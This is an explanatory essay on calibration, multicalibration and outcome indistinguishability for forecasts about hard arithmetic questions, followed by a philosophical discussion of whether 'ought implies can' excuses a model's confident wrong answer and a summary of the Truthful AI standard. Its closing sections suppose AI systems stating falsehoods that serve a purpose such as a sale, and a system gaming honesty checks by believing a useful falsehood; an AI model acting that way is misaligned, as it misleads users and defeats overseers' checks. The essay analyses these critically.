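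One remedy is to measure how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. Here that distance is only 0.1 points. Gopalan and Hu report that smooth calibration error roughly approximates this distance and is efficient to estimate. But no measure yet has every property they would like. Smooth calibration error works for yes-or-no statements but doesn't extend well to questions with many possible answers. One can avoid this problem for the last digit of the smaller prime by treating the question as ten yes-or-no statements, one for each digit.

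### Calibrated without solving anything

A forecaster doesn't need any ability to solve the questions to be calibrated. Gopalan and Hu point out that one who always states the base rate, the share of all the statements that are true, is perfectly calibrated, because the only probability they state matches the frequency of true statements.

Suppose a forecaster ignores the evaluator's products and gives 10% to each of the ten possible last digits every time. Over a thousand products it makes 10,000 forecasts, and exactly 1,000 of the statements are true because each prime has one last digit, so its ECE is zero.

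But none of the 6,000 statements about 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 are true, while about 1,000 (25%) of the 4,000 statements about 1, 3, 7 and 9 are. The forecasts are too high for the first group and too low for the second, and the errors cancel. Anyone can tell which group a statement belongs to by looking at the digit. If a bookmaker sold a 15-cent ticket on every digit that pays $1 if the digit is right, a person who relied on the forecasts would buy none, and would miss an average profit of 10 cents on each ticket for 1, 3, 7 or 9.

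A scoring rule such as the Brier score would rank the 25% forecasts above the 10% ones. But as Gopalan and Hu describe, a poor score may mean either that the outcomes are random or that they follow a rule too complex for the forecaster. The outcomes of determinable questions are never random, so one cannot tell from the score alone whether the forecaster did as well as its computing power allowed.

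### Calibration within every group one can pick out

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) strengthened the definition of calibration to deal with errors that cancel out, because they were concerned about fairness. For example, a bank might assign every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its forecasts would be calibrated for that community but unfair to members who were sure to repay and whom the bank could have identified from its own data.

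Let *C* be a collection of groups. A forecaster is α-calibrated on a group *S* if, for every probability *v* it uses,

|E[*y* − *v* | *x* ∈ *S*, *p*(*x*) = *v*]| ≤ α,

with exceptions allowed for at most a fraction α of the group. It is α-multicalibrated on *C* if it is α-calibrated on every *S* in *C*. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues write the condition with true probabilities in place of *y*, but for a determinable statement the true probability is simply 0 or 1.

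Later work often uses a single number. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the multicalibration error as

max<sub>*g*</sub> Σ<sub>*v*</sub> |E[*g*(*x*) · **1**{*p*(*x*) = *v*} · (*v* − *y*)]|,

where *g*(*x*) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and **1**{…} is 1 when the condition in the braces holds. For the forecaster who always says 10%, the group of statements about 1, 3, 7 and 9 contributes 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, since it contains 40% of the statements and the forecasts are 15 points too low. The other six digits contribute 0.6 × 0.10, which is also 0.06. Moving the forecasts to 25% and 0% brings both figures to zero.

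Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a procedure for producing such forecasts. It starts with the same probability for every case, searches *C* for a group where the forecasts are off, shifts the forecasts for that group, and repeats. Each shift brings the forecasts closer to the truth by at least a fixed amount, so the procedure has to stop. The number of shifts depends on α and on the size of the smallest group, but not on how hard the truth is to compute.

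The requirement depends on which groups are in *C*. Among products whose smaller prime ends in 7, a 25% forecast that it ends in 7 is far too low, because it always does. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weather example to explain why a forecaster should not have to answer for groups like this. Over the same ten days, a forecaster gives a daily 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that her sunny days got worse forecasts than the other city's, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance.

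In the weather example, information was missing, whereas in the product example all the information is available but the computation is out of reach. The definition covers both cases because *C* contains groups for which a bounded computation can check membership using the available data.

### Passing every feasible test

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe the same idea as a contest between a forecaster and an examiner. The examiner's test *A* receives a statement and a truth value, and outputs 1 or 0. The truth value is either the real one, *y*, or a simulated one, *ỹ*, which is 1 with the probability the forecaster gave. The forecaster passes a class of tests if, for every *A* in the class,

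|Pr[*A*(*x*, *y*; *p*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*x*, *ỹ*; *p*) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The *p* after the semicolon means the test may also have some access to the forecasts. The difference between the two probabilities is the test's advantage. Dwork and colleagues prove that when the test has access to the forecast for the statement it is given, passing is equivalent to multicalibration for a closely related collection of groups.

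They give an example close to the case of the primes. Suppose half of all statements are true and half are false, but no efficient observer can tell them apart much better than by guessing. Forecasting 50% for every statement is then "the best computationally feasible understanding of Nature", even though nothing about the statements is random.

With forecasts of 25% for 1, 3, 7 and 9 and 0% for the other digits, the real and simulated truth values always match for the impossible digits, so no test can have an advantage there. If some fast test output 1 more often on the real values for the other four, a bettor could use it to make money. For each product and digit, the bettor would run the test once with the value "true" and once with "false". If it output 1 only for "true", the bettor would buy a $1 ticket on that digit for 25 cents. If it output 1 only for "false", the bettor would sell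 one at that price. Otherwise the bettor would do nothing. The average profit per statement, in dollars, would exactly equal the test's advantage.

Any feasible test that these forecasts failed would therefore also be a feasible way to predict the last digits of prime factors better than chance, and nobody has published one for ordinary computers. Even part of the task looks hard. When the product ends in 1 or 9, telling whether the smaller prime ends in 1 or 9 rather than 3 or 7 amounts to deciding whether some perfect square leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by the product. This is a special case of the quadratic residuosity problem, which cryptographers have relied on since the 1980s. They have not proved that it is hard, so we know only that the 25% forecasts pass every *known* feasible test.

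A few products are exceptions. If the two primes are extremely close together, Fermat's factorization method finds them quickly by searching near the square root of the product. A forecaster who has to pass tests that use this method should give near-certain forecasts for those products. Two random 1,024-bit primes are almost never that close.

"As well calibrated as one can be" has a precise meaning only once someone fixes a class of tests and a tolerance ε. Different classes of tests lead to different forecasts.

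| What the tests can do | Forecasts that pass |
|---|---|
| Compare the overall average with the overall frequency | 10% for every digit |
| Look at the digit as well | 25% for 1, 3, 7 and 9; 0% for the rest |
| Also factor small numbers | Certainty for 3233; as above for 2,048-bit products |
| Anything, with no limit on computation | 0% or 100% for every statement |

The other rows are more than concessions to limited computing power, because feasible tests can separate forecasts that score the same in the last row. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) note in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that when the class contains every possible test, the largest advantage equals the average distance between the forecasts and the truth. By that measure, 25% on each of the four digits is no better than a groundless certainty in 7. The even spread is off by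 0.75 on the right digit and 0.25 on each of three others, or 0.15 per statement. Certainty in 7 is off by 2 in total three times out of four and by nothing otherwise, which also averages 0.15 per statement. But a feasible test that looks only at the digit and the truth value can detect the certain forecaster with the full advantage of 0.15, while no known feasible test has any noticeable advantage against the even spread.

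### Who chooses the tests?

It seems better to choose the tests for a language model by what its users and evaluators can check than by what the model could run within its own computing limits. Using only tests the model could run would give a weaker model an easier standard. A model that could not tell even digits from odd ones might pass by assigning 10% to everything, although its users can tell even from odd and could lose money by relying on it.

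A model can meet a standard chosen in this way without being able to answer the questions. Dwork and colleagues prove that if each test is a circuit of size *s*, some forecaster of size about *s*/ε<sup>2</sup> passes them all to within a tolerance of ε, however complex the truth is. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the forecaster may need to be around 400 times the size of a test, ignoring constants, but this is still far smaller than a circuit that could answer a hard enough question.

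The result is less encouraging when examiners can query the forecaster about other cases or read its code. If each test can make *q* queries, the bound on the forecaster's size grows to *s* · *q*<sup>O(1/ε²)</sup>, and Dwork and colleagues show that, under a plausible conjecture, roughly this growth is unavoidable. An examiner can use the forecaster's answers to easier problems to check its answers to harder ones, and so run tests that would otherwise exceed the examiner's computing power. Dwork and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should at least be able to query an algorithm, since a record of its past forecasts supports only weaker tests.

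The choice of tests also depends on which mistakes matter. Hu and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose image classifier is wrong 1% of the time about whether something is blocking the road. These errors hardly matter if they involve leaves, but they could all involve parked vehicles. A developer with too little data to reduce every kind of error may still have enough to pass tests focused on the serious ones. Multicalibration can also leave rare cases uncovered, because its guarantees for learning apply only to groups above some minimum size.

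### The cost of learning and checking

A forecaster can learn the base rate from relatively few examples. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, the number of examples needed for an error of at most ε grows as 1/ε<sup>2</sup> for plain calibration and, up to logarithmic factors, as 1/ε<sup>3</sup> for multicalibration. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of at most one percentage point takes 10,000 examples for plain calibration and a million for multicalibration. The extra examples are needed when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. For a small, fixed number of groups, 1/ε<sup>2</sup> is still enough. For primes, a forecaster can use arithmetic to work out most of what it would otherwise have to learn from examples.

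Computation can be a more serious obstacle. The procedure of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues repeatedly searches for a group where the forecasts are off, and *C* may contain too many groups to check one by one. They show that this search is in general as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, its worst-case running time grows as some fixed power of the number of groups. A compact multicalibrated forecaster can therefore exist even though no feasible method would find it from data.

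Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, shows that evaluating a forecaster can be harder than training one. For some classes of groups, a fast algorithm can learn a multicalibrated forecaster with the help of a standard learning routine. But unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no fast algorithm can accurately estimate, for these classes, the multicalibration error of a forecaster that someone else supplied.

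The trouble comes from the number of different probabilities the model uses. For each one, the checker must allow for forecasts that are too high or too low, so *m* probabilities give 2<sup>*m*</sup> combinations, each requiring a separate search. A model that only forecasts 0% or 25% requires four searches, while one that uses every whole percentage from 0 to 100 requires 2<sup>101</sup>. Okoroafor also gives a shortcut with fewer than 4*m* searches, but its estimate can be off by a factor of √*m*, or about 10 for the 101 percentages.

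### Which group does a single question belong to?

A user who asks about one product may want to know whether 25% is right for that product. The product belongs to many groups, such as products that end in 3 or products with 617 digits, and such groups can have different frequencies. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The narrowest class of all contains only the product itself, where the frequency is 0 or 1 and there are no statistics to consult. Dwork and colleagues observe that people also end up in classes of one when a data set describes them in enough detail, and that scholars have debated the meaning of individual probabilities for decades without settling it.

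Multicalibration removes the need to pick one group, because the forecasts have to be right on average in all of them. It still doesn't single out one correct number for each question. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster may give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and another 30%, even though each is right on average over its own set of days.

A rich enough class of tests can rule out large disagreements of this kind. Anyone who can run both forecasters can pick out the cases where one gives 60% and the other gives 30%. The true frequency in that group cannot be close to both figures, so if the group is large enough and *C* includes it, at least one forecaster fails.

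That argument does not help with a question that has few similar questions to compare it with, such as the leading digit of the third number in the Benford test. Benford's law is surely a better guide to that digit than giving all nine digits equal probability, but the support for this comes from a mathematical argument, backed by powers small enough to check. Nobody can work out the leading digits of comparable towers of exponents, so there is no track record of forecasts about them.

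### When the mix of questions changes

All these guarantees apply to a particular collection of statements, but users may ask about a different one. Suppose a model reports a factor's last digit for every product and always states 62.5% confidence. If half the products are short enough for it to factor correctly, and it guesses among four digits for the rest, it is right 62.5% of the time and perfectly calibrated. If users then send it only 2,048-bit products, its accuracy falls to 25%, but it still states 62.5% confidence.

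A model that assigned 100% confidence to the short products and 25% to the long ones would remain calibrated on any mixture of the two. More generally, a forecaster who is calibrated on each of several non-overlapping groups is calibrated on every mixture of them. Gopalan and Hu list adaptation to new populations among the uses researchers have found for multicalibration.

A forecast based on past frequencies in a group can become wrong when those frequencies change. For example, a forecaster given the product of two large primes might assign a 25% probability to the smaller one ending in 7. If the evaluator began to choose only smaller primes that end in 7, that forecast would be wrong, and no known feasible test of the products would reveal the change. The forecaster could still adjust if it learned the answers afterwards. Theorists study this as online calibration, where a forecaster states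 a probability in each round and then sees the outcome, which an opponent may have chosen to make the forecasts miscalibrated. Every deterministic rule fails, because the opponent can predict the next forecast and make the statement true exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can keep the total calibration error over *T* rounds to about *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. Over a million rounds, the total is 10,000, an average of one percentage point per round, again ignoring constants. Gopalan and Hu report that researchers have since improved this rate slightly and proved that no forecaster can bring the total below about *T*<sup>0.544</sup>. These results assume that someone reveals the true answer after every forecast. For the 2,048-bit products, only a person who had the primes from the start could do that.

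## Does "ought implies can" excuse a wrong answer?

Suppose a model receives the evaluator's 2,048-bit product and replies "7" without any qualification, but the smaller prime ends in 3. Someone could defend the model like this:

1. If the model did something wrong, it is because it ought to have answered truthfully.
2. If it ought to have answered truthfully, then it could have.
3. It could not have, because it had no feasible way to compute the digit.
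4. Therefore, it did nothing wrong.

The second premise applies the principle that "ought" implies "can". As Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) state it, whenever someone ought to do something, they are able to do it. They list Immanuel Kant, Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and Derek Parfit among those who accepted it. Kant wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that an action to which "ought" applies must be possible under natural conditions. Most supporters think the principle is true because of what the words mean. It also fits how people decide what to do, since there is no point in considering an option they don't have. The model's defender uses the principle to argue that if the model could not do something, it had no obligation to do it.

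### What can the model do?

The word "can" is flexible. Carr (2021), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, points out that in one sense she can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, because her skeleton allows it and she would only need to stretch regularly for a few years. In another sense she can't, because she would fall if she tried now. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends "ought implies can" for a demanding sense of "can", which requires both the ability and the opportunity to act at the time of the obligation.

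A model that multiplies well on a scratchpad has a general ability to multiply two 20-digit numbers. But it cannot multiply them on a particular occasion if a server fault cuts off its reply, or within its budget if it must answer at once. Someone who wants to excuse a wrong answer therefore has to say which kind of inability they mean. The distinction hardly matters for the 2,048-bit number, because the model cannot factor it in any of these senses.

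In one sense, the model can still state the true digit, since it can print "3" as easily as "7", just as a burglar who doesn't know a safe's combination can turn the dial to the right numbers. But the model has no good reason to pick "3". Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, counts an option as beyond someone's capacities if they cannot take it on the basis of good enough reasoning. In that sense, the model cannot state the true digit, although it has a 25% chance of doing so by luck.

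### Is the principle true?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 1984 that "ought" does not strictly imply "can". In his example, Adam promises at noon to meet Brown at 6:00 p.m., but at 5:00 he goes to a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place. If "ought" entails "can", Adam's obligation disappears at 5:00, when it becomes too late to keep the promise. But if Adam phones from the cinema at 6:00, Brown can naturally reply that Adam ought to be there now, even though Brown knows he can't be. Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that, in conversation, "ought" merely suggests "can". People often use "ought" to give advice, which is pointless if the listener cannot follow it, so listeners assume that they can. They don't assume this when the speaker is complaining.

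If he is right, the evaluator can complain that the model ought to have given the true digit, and the model's inability does not rebut the complaint. But his account treats the step from "ought" to "can" as a conversational suggestion. Listeners should be able to work out such a suggestion from what the speaker said, and the speaker should be able to cancel it, as in "Some of the guests left. In fact, they all did." *‘Ought Implies Can’: Not So Pragmatic After All* argues that the step often fails both tests. Streumer (2003), in *Does ‘Ought’ Conversationally Implicate ‘Can’?*, defends a version of the entailment that takes account of tense. A defender of the principle can say that Adam had an obligation while he could still keep the promise, and that Brown is really complaining about what Adam did at 5:00.

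The evaluator cannot make the same complaint about the model, because the model was never able to find the digit. So it seems fairest to grant the principle and see how much it excuses.

### What ought the model to have done?

"Answer truthfully" could mean "state the true answer". The model could have done that only by luck, so if "ought implies can" holds, it had no obligation to. But the instruction could also mean "do not assert what is false", and the model could easily have complied with that by replying "I don't know" or "It ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9". Its mistake was to assert a wrong digit, so the defence that it could not work out the right one seems plausible only if "answer truthfully" changes meaning partway through the argument.

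The model could also have met the norm "match your confidence to what you can work out". Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, which is enough to arrive at 25% without factoring anything. A model that replies "7, and I'm 97% sure" breaks this norm even if the prime does end in 7.

A model that always abstained would be useless, so avoiding falsehoods cannot be its only obligation. "Ought implies can" doesn't excuse such a model for saying "I don't know" when asked to factor 3233, because it can factor that number.

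### When abstaining is not an option

Suppose the evaluator's software accepts only a single digit for each product. Smithies describes a similar forced choice, in which someone has to sort a list of 50 theorems and 50 false statements, all too complicated for the person to do better than chance. He thinks the reasonable credence in each statement is 50%, even though each is either provable or refutable.

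Across a thousand products, a model that always picks one of the four possible digits will be wrong about 750 times, and it can't feasibly do better, so the defence works for these errors. The defence is weaker for a model that picks at random from all ten digits. That model will be wrong about 900 times, and it could have avoided about 150 of those errors by ruling out digits such as 4.

A forced reply is also probably not an assertion. A student who ticks a box in an exam that doesn't allow blanks isn't vouching for the answer, and the examiner knows this. If the software passes the digit on to someone else as a finding, that person receives a false statement, but the person to blame is whoever removed the option of abstaining. *Counterexamples to ought implies can* quotes an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which a man thinks he should pick up broken glass from a path where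 children walk barefoot. If some of the children tie him to a tree, he can complain that they are keeping him from his duty. Stocker rejected the principle, so for him the man still ought to pick up the glass, but someone who accepts the principle can also blame the children.

### When the model doesn't know it is stuck

A model may also fail to detect that a question is too hard for it to compute. For example, it might work through what looks like a factorisation, arrive at a prime ending in 7, and assign high confidence to the result. It is able to print "I don't know", but its reasoning gives it no grounds to do so. If a model "can" do only what it has good enough reasons to do, it apparently cannot abstain either, and the "ought implies can" defence looks much stronger.

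A model can usually check its answer to a factoring question by multiplying the factors, which is slow by hand but takes one step with a calculator. If the factors are wrong, the product will not match the evaluator's number, so a model able to do this check could have discovered its mistake. But some questions have no quick check, such as the leading digit of the third number in the Benford test, and a model that has to answer at once cannot check at all. In either case, the model has to rely on general evidence about how often its long calculations go wrong. How well models can use such evidence is an empirical question.

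If the model had no such evidence either, it seems unfair to blame it for answering. But that doesn't make its 97% confidence a good credence. Smithies gives the example of people with Capgras delusion, who cannot give up the belief that an impostor has replaced their spouse. The belief is still irrational. Similarly, a user who bets on the model's answer at the stated odds will lose money on average, whether or not the model could have known better.

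### Being wrong and being to blame

Smithies answers a version of the defence that concerns logical omniscience, or certainty of every logical truth. The argument is that if rationality required people to be omniscient, then they ought to be, and so they could be. Since they can't be, rationality doesn't require it. Smithies replies that "ought" has two senses. In the thin sense, people ought to meet whatever ideal a standard sets, whether or not they can. In the thick sense, they ought to do only what others could fairly hold them responsible for, which depends on their abilities. Ideal rationality requires omniscience only in the thin sense, and "ought" implies "can" only in the thick sense, so the argument's two premises are never true together.

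The defence of the model has a similar weakness. It shows at most that the model is not to blame, but a blameless answer can still fall short of a standard. It is also unclear whether anyone can fairly blame a language model for anything. If no one can, the model doesn't need an excuse, but one can still judge whether its answers are true and its credences are reasonable.

The philosopher William Alston used this kind of separation in 1988 to address a problem about belief. Obligations seem to require control, but people cannot believe things at will. Nobody can simply decide to believe that the United States is still a British colony, even for a large reward. Alston therefore gave up the idea that people have obligations to believe, but kept the idea that some beliefs are better than others. Richard Feldman replied in 2000 that some obligations come with a role, regardless of how well a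 person can play it. Chefs ought to make delicious food, and jugglers ought to keep the balls in the air. He applied this to belief too, writing that it is "our plight to be believers" and that we "ought to do it right."

Feldman's reply explains why we criticise a delusion that someone cannot help. But the standard for performing a role well must also be realistic. A juggler who cannot keep a thousand balls in the air isn't a bad juggler. Similarly, someone whose role is to answer questions can perform it well without being able to factor a 617-digit number, but not if they invent an answer. Alston's worry also applies less to assertion than to belief, since people who cannot help being sure of something can usually avoid asserting it.

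### Is there a duty to believe the truth?

On one simple norm, a person ought to believe a statement if and only if it is true. Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007), in *Does thought imply ought?*, argue against it. There are far too many truths for anyone to believe them all, and some are too complex to grasp. Others, such as "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining", become false as soon as anyone believes them, yet the norm requires people to believe them while they are true.

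The truth about the last digit of the smaller prime is not self-defeating in this way, because the evaluator believes it without making it false. The only obstacle for the model is the amount of computation required. So if "ought" implies "can", the norm has a problem even without the puzzle about rain.

Whiting, in *Should I believe the truth*, replies that the norm should instead be that a person *may* believe a statement if and only if it is true. People then don't have to believe every truth, but they may not believe falsehoods. The model can comply by having no belief about the digit. Wei (2019), in *The Permissible Norm of Truth and “Ought Implies Can”*, argues that this version has a similar problem. It permits people to believe truths that they cannot believe, and permission to do the impossible may make no more sense than an obligation to do it. This is a problem for a general theory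 of belief, but it does little to defend the model, because the model can still obey the ban on false beliefs.

A model that can't identify the right digit can't use Whiting's norm to decide which digit it may believe in. For such cases, Timothy Williamson adds further norms to his primary norm for belief, which is to believe only what one knows. From it he derives a secondary norm, to be the kind of person who generally complies with the primary norm, and a tertiary norm, to do what such a person would do in the situation. A belief that meets the primary norm is justified, while one that meets only the tertiary norm is excused.

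Suppose a model reports a wrong product from a calculator with a hidden fault. A careful speaker would have done the same, so by Williamson's standards the model has an excuse but no justification. This seems fair to the user, who got a wrong answer and has reason to complain even if the model did its best. A model that answers "7" as a pure guess doesn't even have an excuse, because a speaker who tried to assert only what they knew would have abstained.

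Critics think this treats reasonable people too harshly. Williamson argues that meeting the tertiary norm only excuses a belief, because some beliefs seem to meet it but are intuitively unjustified. In *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, Dykstra argues that these beliefs don't meet the norm when it is stated more carefully. If so, Williamson needs another reason to deny that meeting it makes a belief justified. A credence of 25% in "the digit is 7" supports the critics, because an excuse suggests that something went wrong, and nobody could have reasoned better without a feasible method of factoring.

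### Ideals out of reach

David Christensen, Smithies and Carr all defend standards of rationality that no human can meet. Christensen argued in 2004 that we need not "grade on effort". People judge chess games and scientific theories by standards that nobody fully meets, and can still tell better ones from worse. He also explained why the ideal should include every logical truth but not every fact. In his example, Kelly knows she is near a grizzly bear cub and that anyone near one is in danger, but doesn't put the two together. Cherry also knows that such cubs mean danger but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. If we removed every failure like hers, the result would be logical omniscience.

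However, Kelly missed one easy step, whereas no known method would find the evaluator's primes in a feasible number of steps. According to *Epistemological strata and the rules of right reason* (Cummins, Poirier and Roth, 2004), a cornerstone of naturalistic epistemology, which draws on the sciences of the mind, is that people can't be required to do what they cannot do. On that view, Kelly fell short by missing the step, but the model didn't fall short by failing to find the primes.

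Smithies keeps both verdicts by separating ideal standards from ordinary ones. He uses a case from Christensen's *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (2007), in which someone has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times. By ideal standards, they should be certain that it is correct, and so should bet their house against a nickel on it. By ordinary standards, this would be reckless, because people make mistakes. For Smithies, the ordinary standard is to take the best option within one's capacities. He compares this to a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally, the player would shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might hit his opponent, so he should leave the court at once.

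Carr explains the two standards using the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "ought". On this account, a person ought to do something if they do it in all the best possibilities compatible with the circumstances the speaker holds fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true and rely on the same library rules, but different circumstances are held fixed. Carr thinks ideal and ordinary standards of rationality also differ in which circumstances are held fixed.

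Her account implies several answers to how confident the model ought to be that the smaller prime factor of the evaluator's product ends in 7.

| What we hold fixed about the model | Credence it ought to have in "7" |
|---|---|
| No limits on its reasoning | 0% or 100%, whichever is right |
| It cannot factor the product | 25% |
| It also has no way to rule out any last digit | 10% |
| It cannot help being sure of 7 | 100% |

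The last row shows the danger of treating every limitation as fixed, since the model's overconfidence would then count as an excuse for being overconfident. Carr sees no clear principle for deciding which limitations should count. People usually make allowances for limited memory but not for drivers who overrate their own skill. Yet many biases are just as universal as memory limits, and people can improve their memory too. She concludes that the line depends on convention or context.

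When judging what an AI system can do, it seems reasonable to count limits on time, memory and tools, which an evaluator can set in advance and report. Overconfidence should not count as a limit, because it is one of the things the evaluator is trying to measure. The choice of which limits to count is still a convention, but it is useful.

Carr thinks only ideal standards avoid such arbitrary choices and are therefore our only guide to the fundamental nature of rationality. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) replies that we also have to confirm that results about idealised reasoners hold in other settings. This matters for the evaluator's question. The ideal credence there is 0% or 100%, but a model that tried to imitate it by picking a digit and being certain would do worse than one that stayed at 25%.

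### Getting closer to the ideal

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that an ideal can guide reasoners who will never reach it, because they can get closer to it. The model that gave 25% to each of 1, 3 and 7 but 40% to 9 guaranteed a bookmaker a profit of 15 cents. If it lowers its credence in 9 to 30%, the guaranteed profit falls to 5 cents, though its credences still add up to 105%.

This works well when the ideal is coherence among possibilities that the model cannot rule out, but badly when the ideal is omniscience, because a lucky guess can come closer to omniscience than a sensible estimate does. In the forced choice with 100 statements, someone who gives each a credence of 50% has a total squared error of 100 × 0.5<sup>2</sup> = 25. Someone who guesses with complete certainty and happens to get 80 right has an error of 20. Smithies therefore thinks we should measure how close a person's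 *reasoning* is to ideal reasoning, and guessing is far from it.

Carr adds an example of a valid step that seems irrational. Someone infers directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved this theorem, but a person who jumps to it without intermediate steps seems to have made a lucky guess. An ideal reasoner could make this inference, but it is irrational by ordinary standards. Carr suggests that people need to share rules of reasoning simple enough for others to check, so that they can trust each other's conclusions. By such rules, a model that jumps from the product to the correct digit, without a method anyone can check, is not justified in being sure of it.

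### How much can a theory demand of a machine?

Stenseke applies complexity theory to moral obligations. If a theory requires a machine to put 20 actions in the best possible order, the machine has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders to compare, which would take 77 years at a billion per second. He surveys such problems for the main families of moral theory, finds most of them intractable, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

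His moral tractability thesis holds that the limits of tractable computation constrain moral behaviour and thinking. He infers that a moral theory meant to guide an agent should set problems the agent has the resources to solve. If it doesn't, we should revise it. He also uses the thesis to judge responsibility. When an agent behaves badly, we can ask whether it lacked time, memory, knowledge or some other resource it needed. If it lacked nothing it needed and the demands were fair, we have a reason to hold it responsible.

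Much of this carries over to belief and assertion. The rule "State the true answer to every determinable question" is useless as guidance because no model can follow it, and it may even be self-defeating. Stenseke notes that an agent can sometimes do better by a moral theory's own standards if it follows a different theory. Likewise, a model that tries to give the true answer to every question will probably assert more falsehoods than one that answers only when it has a reliable method.

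Complexity theory is a weaker excuse for a model's false assertion than it might seem. In Stenseke's examples, even an approximately optimal action can be intractable to find, but on the evaluator's question, the model can reach a credence of 25% from a few facts about primes and can write "I don't know" in a few tokens. Complexity classes also describe how a problem's difficulty grows with input size, usually in the worst case, not how hard a particular instance is. Factoring is hard in general, as far as anyone knows, but that doesn't excuse a wrong answer about 3233. Excusing the model requires showing that it couldn't have answered this particular question within its actual budget.

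### Does the developer's ability count?

"Ought implies can" links an agent's obligations to that same agent's abilities. A surgeon could restore someone's sight, but that doesn't mean the person ought to read a sign today. Similarly, a model that cannot recognise its own limits might have been able to if its developer had trained it differently, but that doesn't mean it ought to recognise them now. One could say that the model "can" recognise them in the sense that Carr can reach her ankles after years of stretching, but she would do the stretching herself, whereas the developer does the retraining and arguably produces a different model.

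The developer's ability is better evidence than the model's of what the developer ought to do. No known method can factor the evaluator's number on an ordinary computer, so developers have no obligation to build a system that does. But they may well be able to build one that gives 25% or abstains. If they instead release a model that confidently answers "7", the model's inability to do better doesn't excuse them. This distinction also matters when writing a standard about negligent falsehoods, because "could feasibly have recognised" might refer to the existing system or to one the developer could have built.

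Developers can also take on obligations by making promises. *Counterexamples to ought implies can* reports a puzzle from the philosopher Julia Driver. Promising to do something seems to create an obligation to do it, and obligations seem to imply ability, but people sometimes make promises they cannot keep. A company that advertises a model that is always right makes such a promise. Someone who accepts "ought implies can" has to say that the company has no obligation to provide the model, since nobody can. They can still say that the company ought not to have made the promise and ought to tell users which questions the model cannot answer, since it is able to do both.

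## What do published standards for AI ask for?

A standard for AI statements needs a rule for wrong answers that a model had no way to recognise as wrong. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes judging the model by what AI systems of its time can do, regardless of its own abilities. The proposal is for a rule that a regulator or an industry body could enforce, with certifiers who test systems before release and adjudicators who rule on complaints afterwards. AI companies also publish documents describing how they want their own models to behave, which cover uncertainty among other topics.

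### Why truthfulness and not honesty

Evans and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent falsehoods that a system selects because they serve some purpose, such as making a sale. A rule that a system may assert only what it believes would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to find out what the system believes, and it is unclear whether current systems believe anything. A developer could also make a system's lies hard to detect by making its inner workings hard to interpret. Large systems may also have many parts, and could mislead people the way a company does when its spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false.

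If training rewards a system both for being honest and for stating a useful falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. For example, a sales model that believed its product could factor any number would pass an honesty check while misleading customers.

Checking truthfulness means comparing a statement with the world, regardless of what the speaker believes. An evaluator who has kept the two primes can mark "7" wrong without knowing how the model arrived at it. Evans and colleagues still see honesty checks as a useful supplement, because if a usually truthful system is also honest, its rare falsehoods are less likely to be ones it chose in order to do harm.

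### Suspected and negligent falsehoods

The standard covers suspected falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, because nobody can avoid every falsehood and the people enforcing the standard won't always know what is false. What counts as unacceptably likely depends on the context and on how much confidence the wording conveys. For example, "The smaller prime does not end in 7" has a 75% chance of being true, but stating it without qualification conveys more certainty than that.

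A suspected falsehood is negligent if an AI system could feasibly have recognised that it was unacceptably likely to be false. Evans and colleagues give three factors for deciding this:

- the information that the system in question had access to;
- the ability of contemporary AI to understand the topic;
- the epistemic standards people apply, which may differ between fields.

The information factor protects a model that relied on a source it had good reason to trust, such as a calculator with a hidden fault, but not a developer or owner who should have given the system better information. If a bank never updates its chatbot and the chatbot quotes last year's interest rates, the bank is plausibly as responsible as if the chatbot had access to the new ones. Users may want stricter epistemic standards for legal information than for television recommendations. The system's reason for making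 the statement doesn't count, so a sales pitch and an innocent mistake are judged the same way.

### Scoring a statement

An evaluator could judge whether a statement was negligent by comparing it with what other systems built for similar purposes would say in the same situation. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. The claim was negligent if nearly every comparable system would have made a more accurate one or said "I don't know".

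They also describe a numerical method. Human evaluators, who may use AI and any information that has come to light since the statement was made, score its accuracy between 0 and 1. A group of benchmark AI systems also scores it. If both scores fall below a set threshold, the statement counts as a negligent suspected falsehood.

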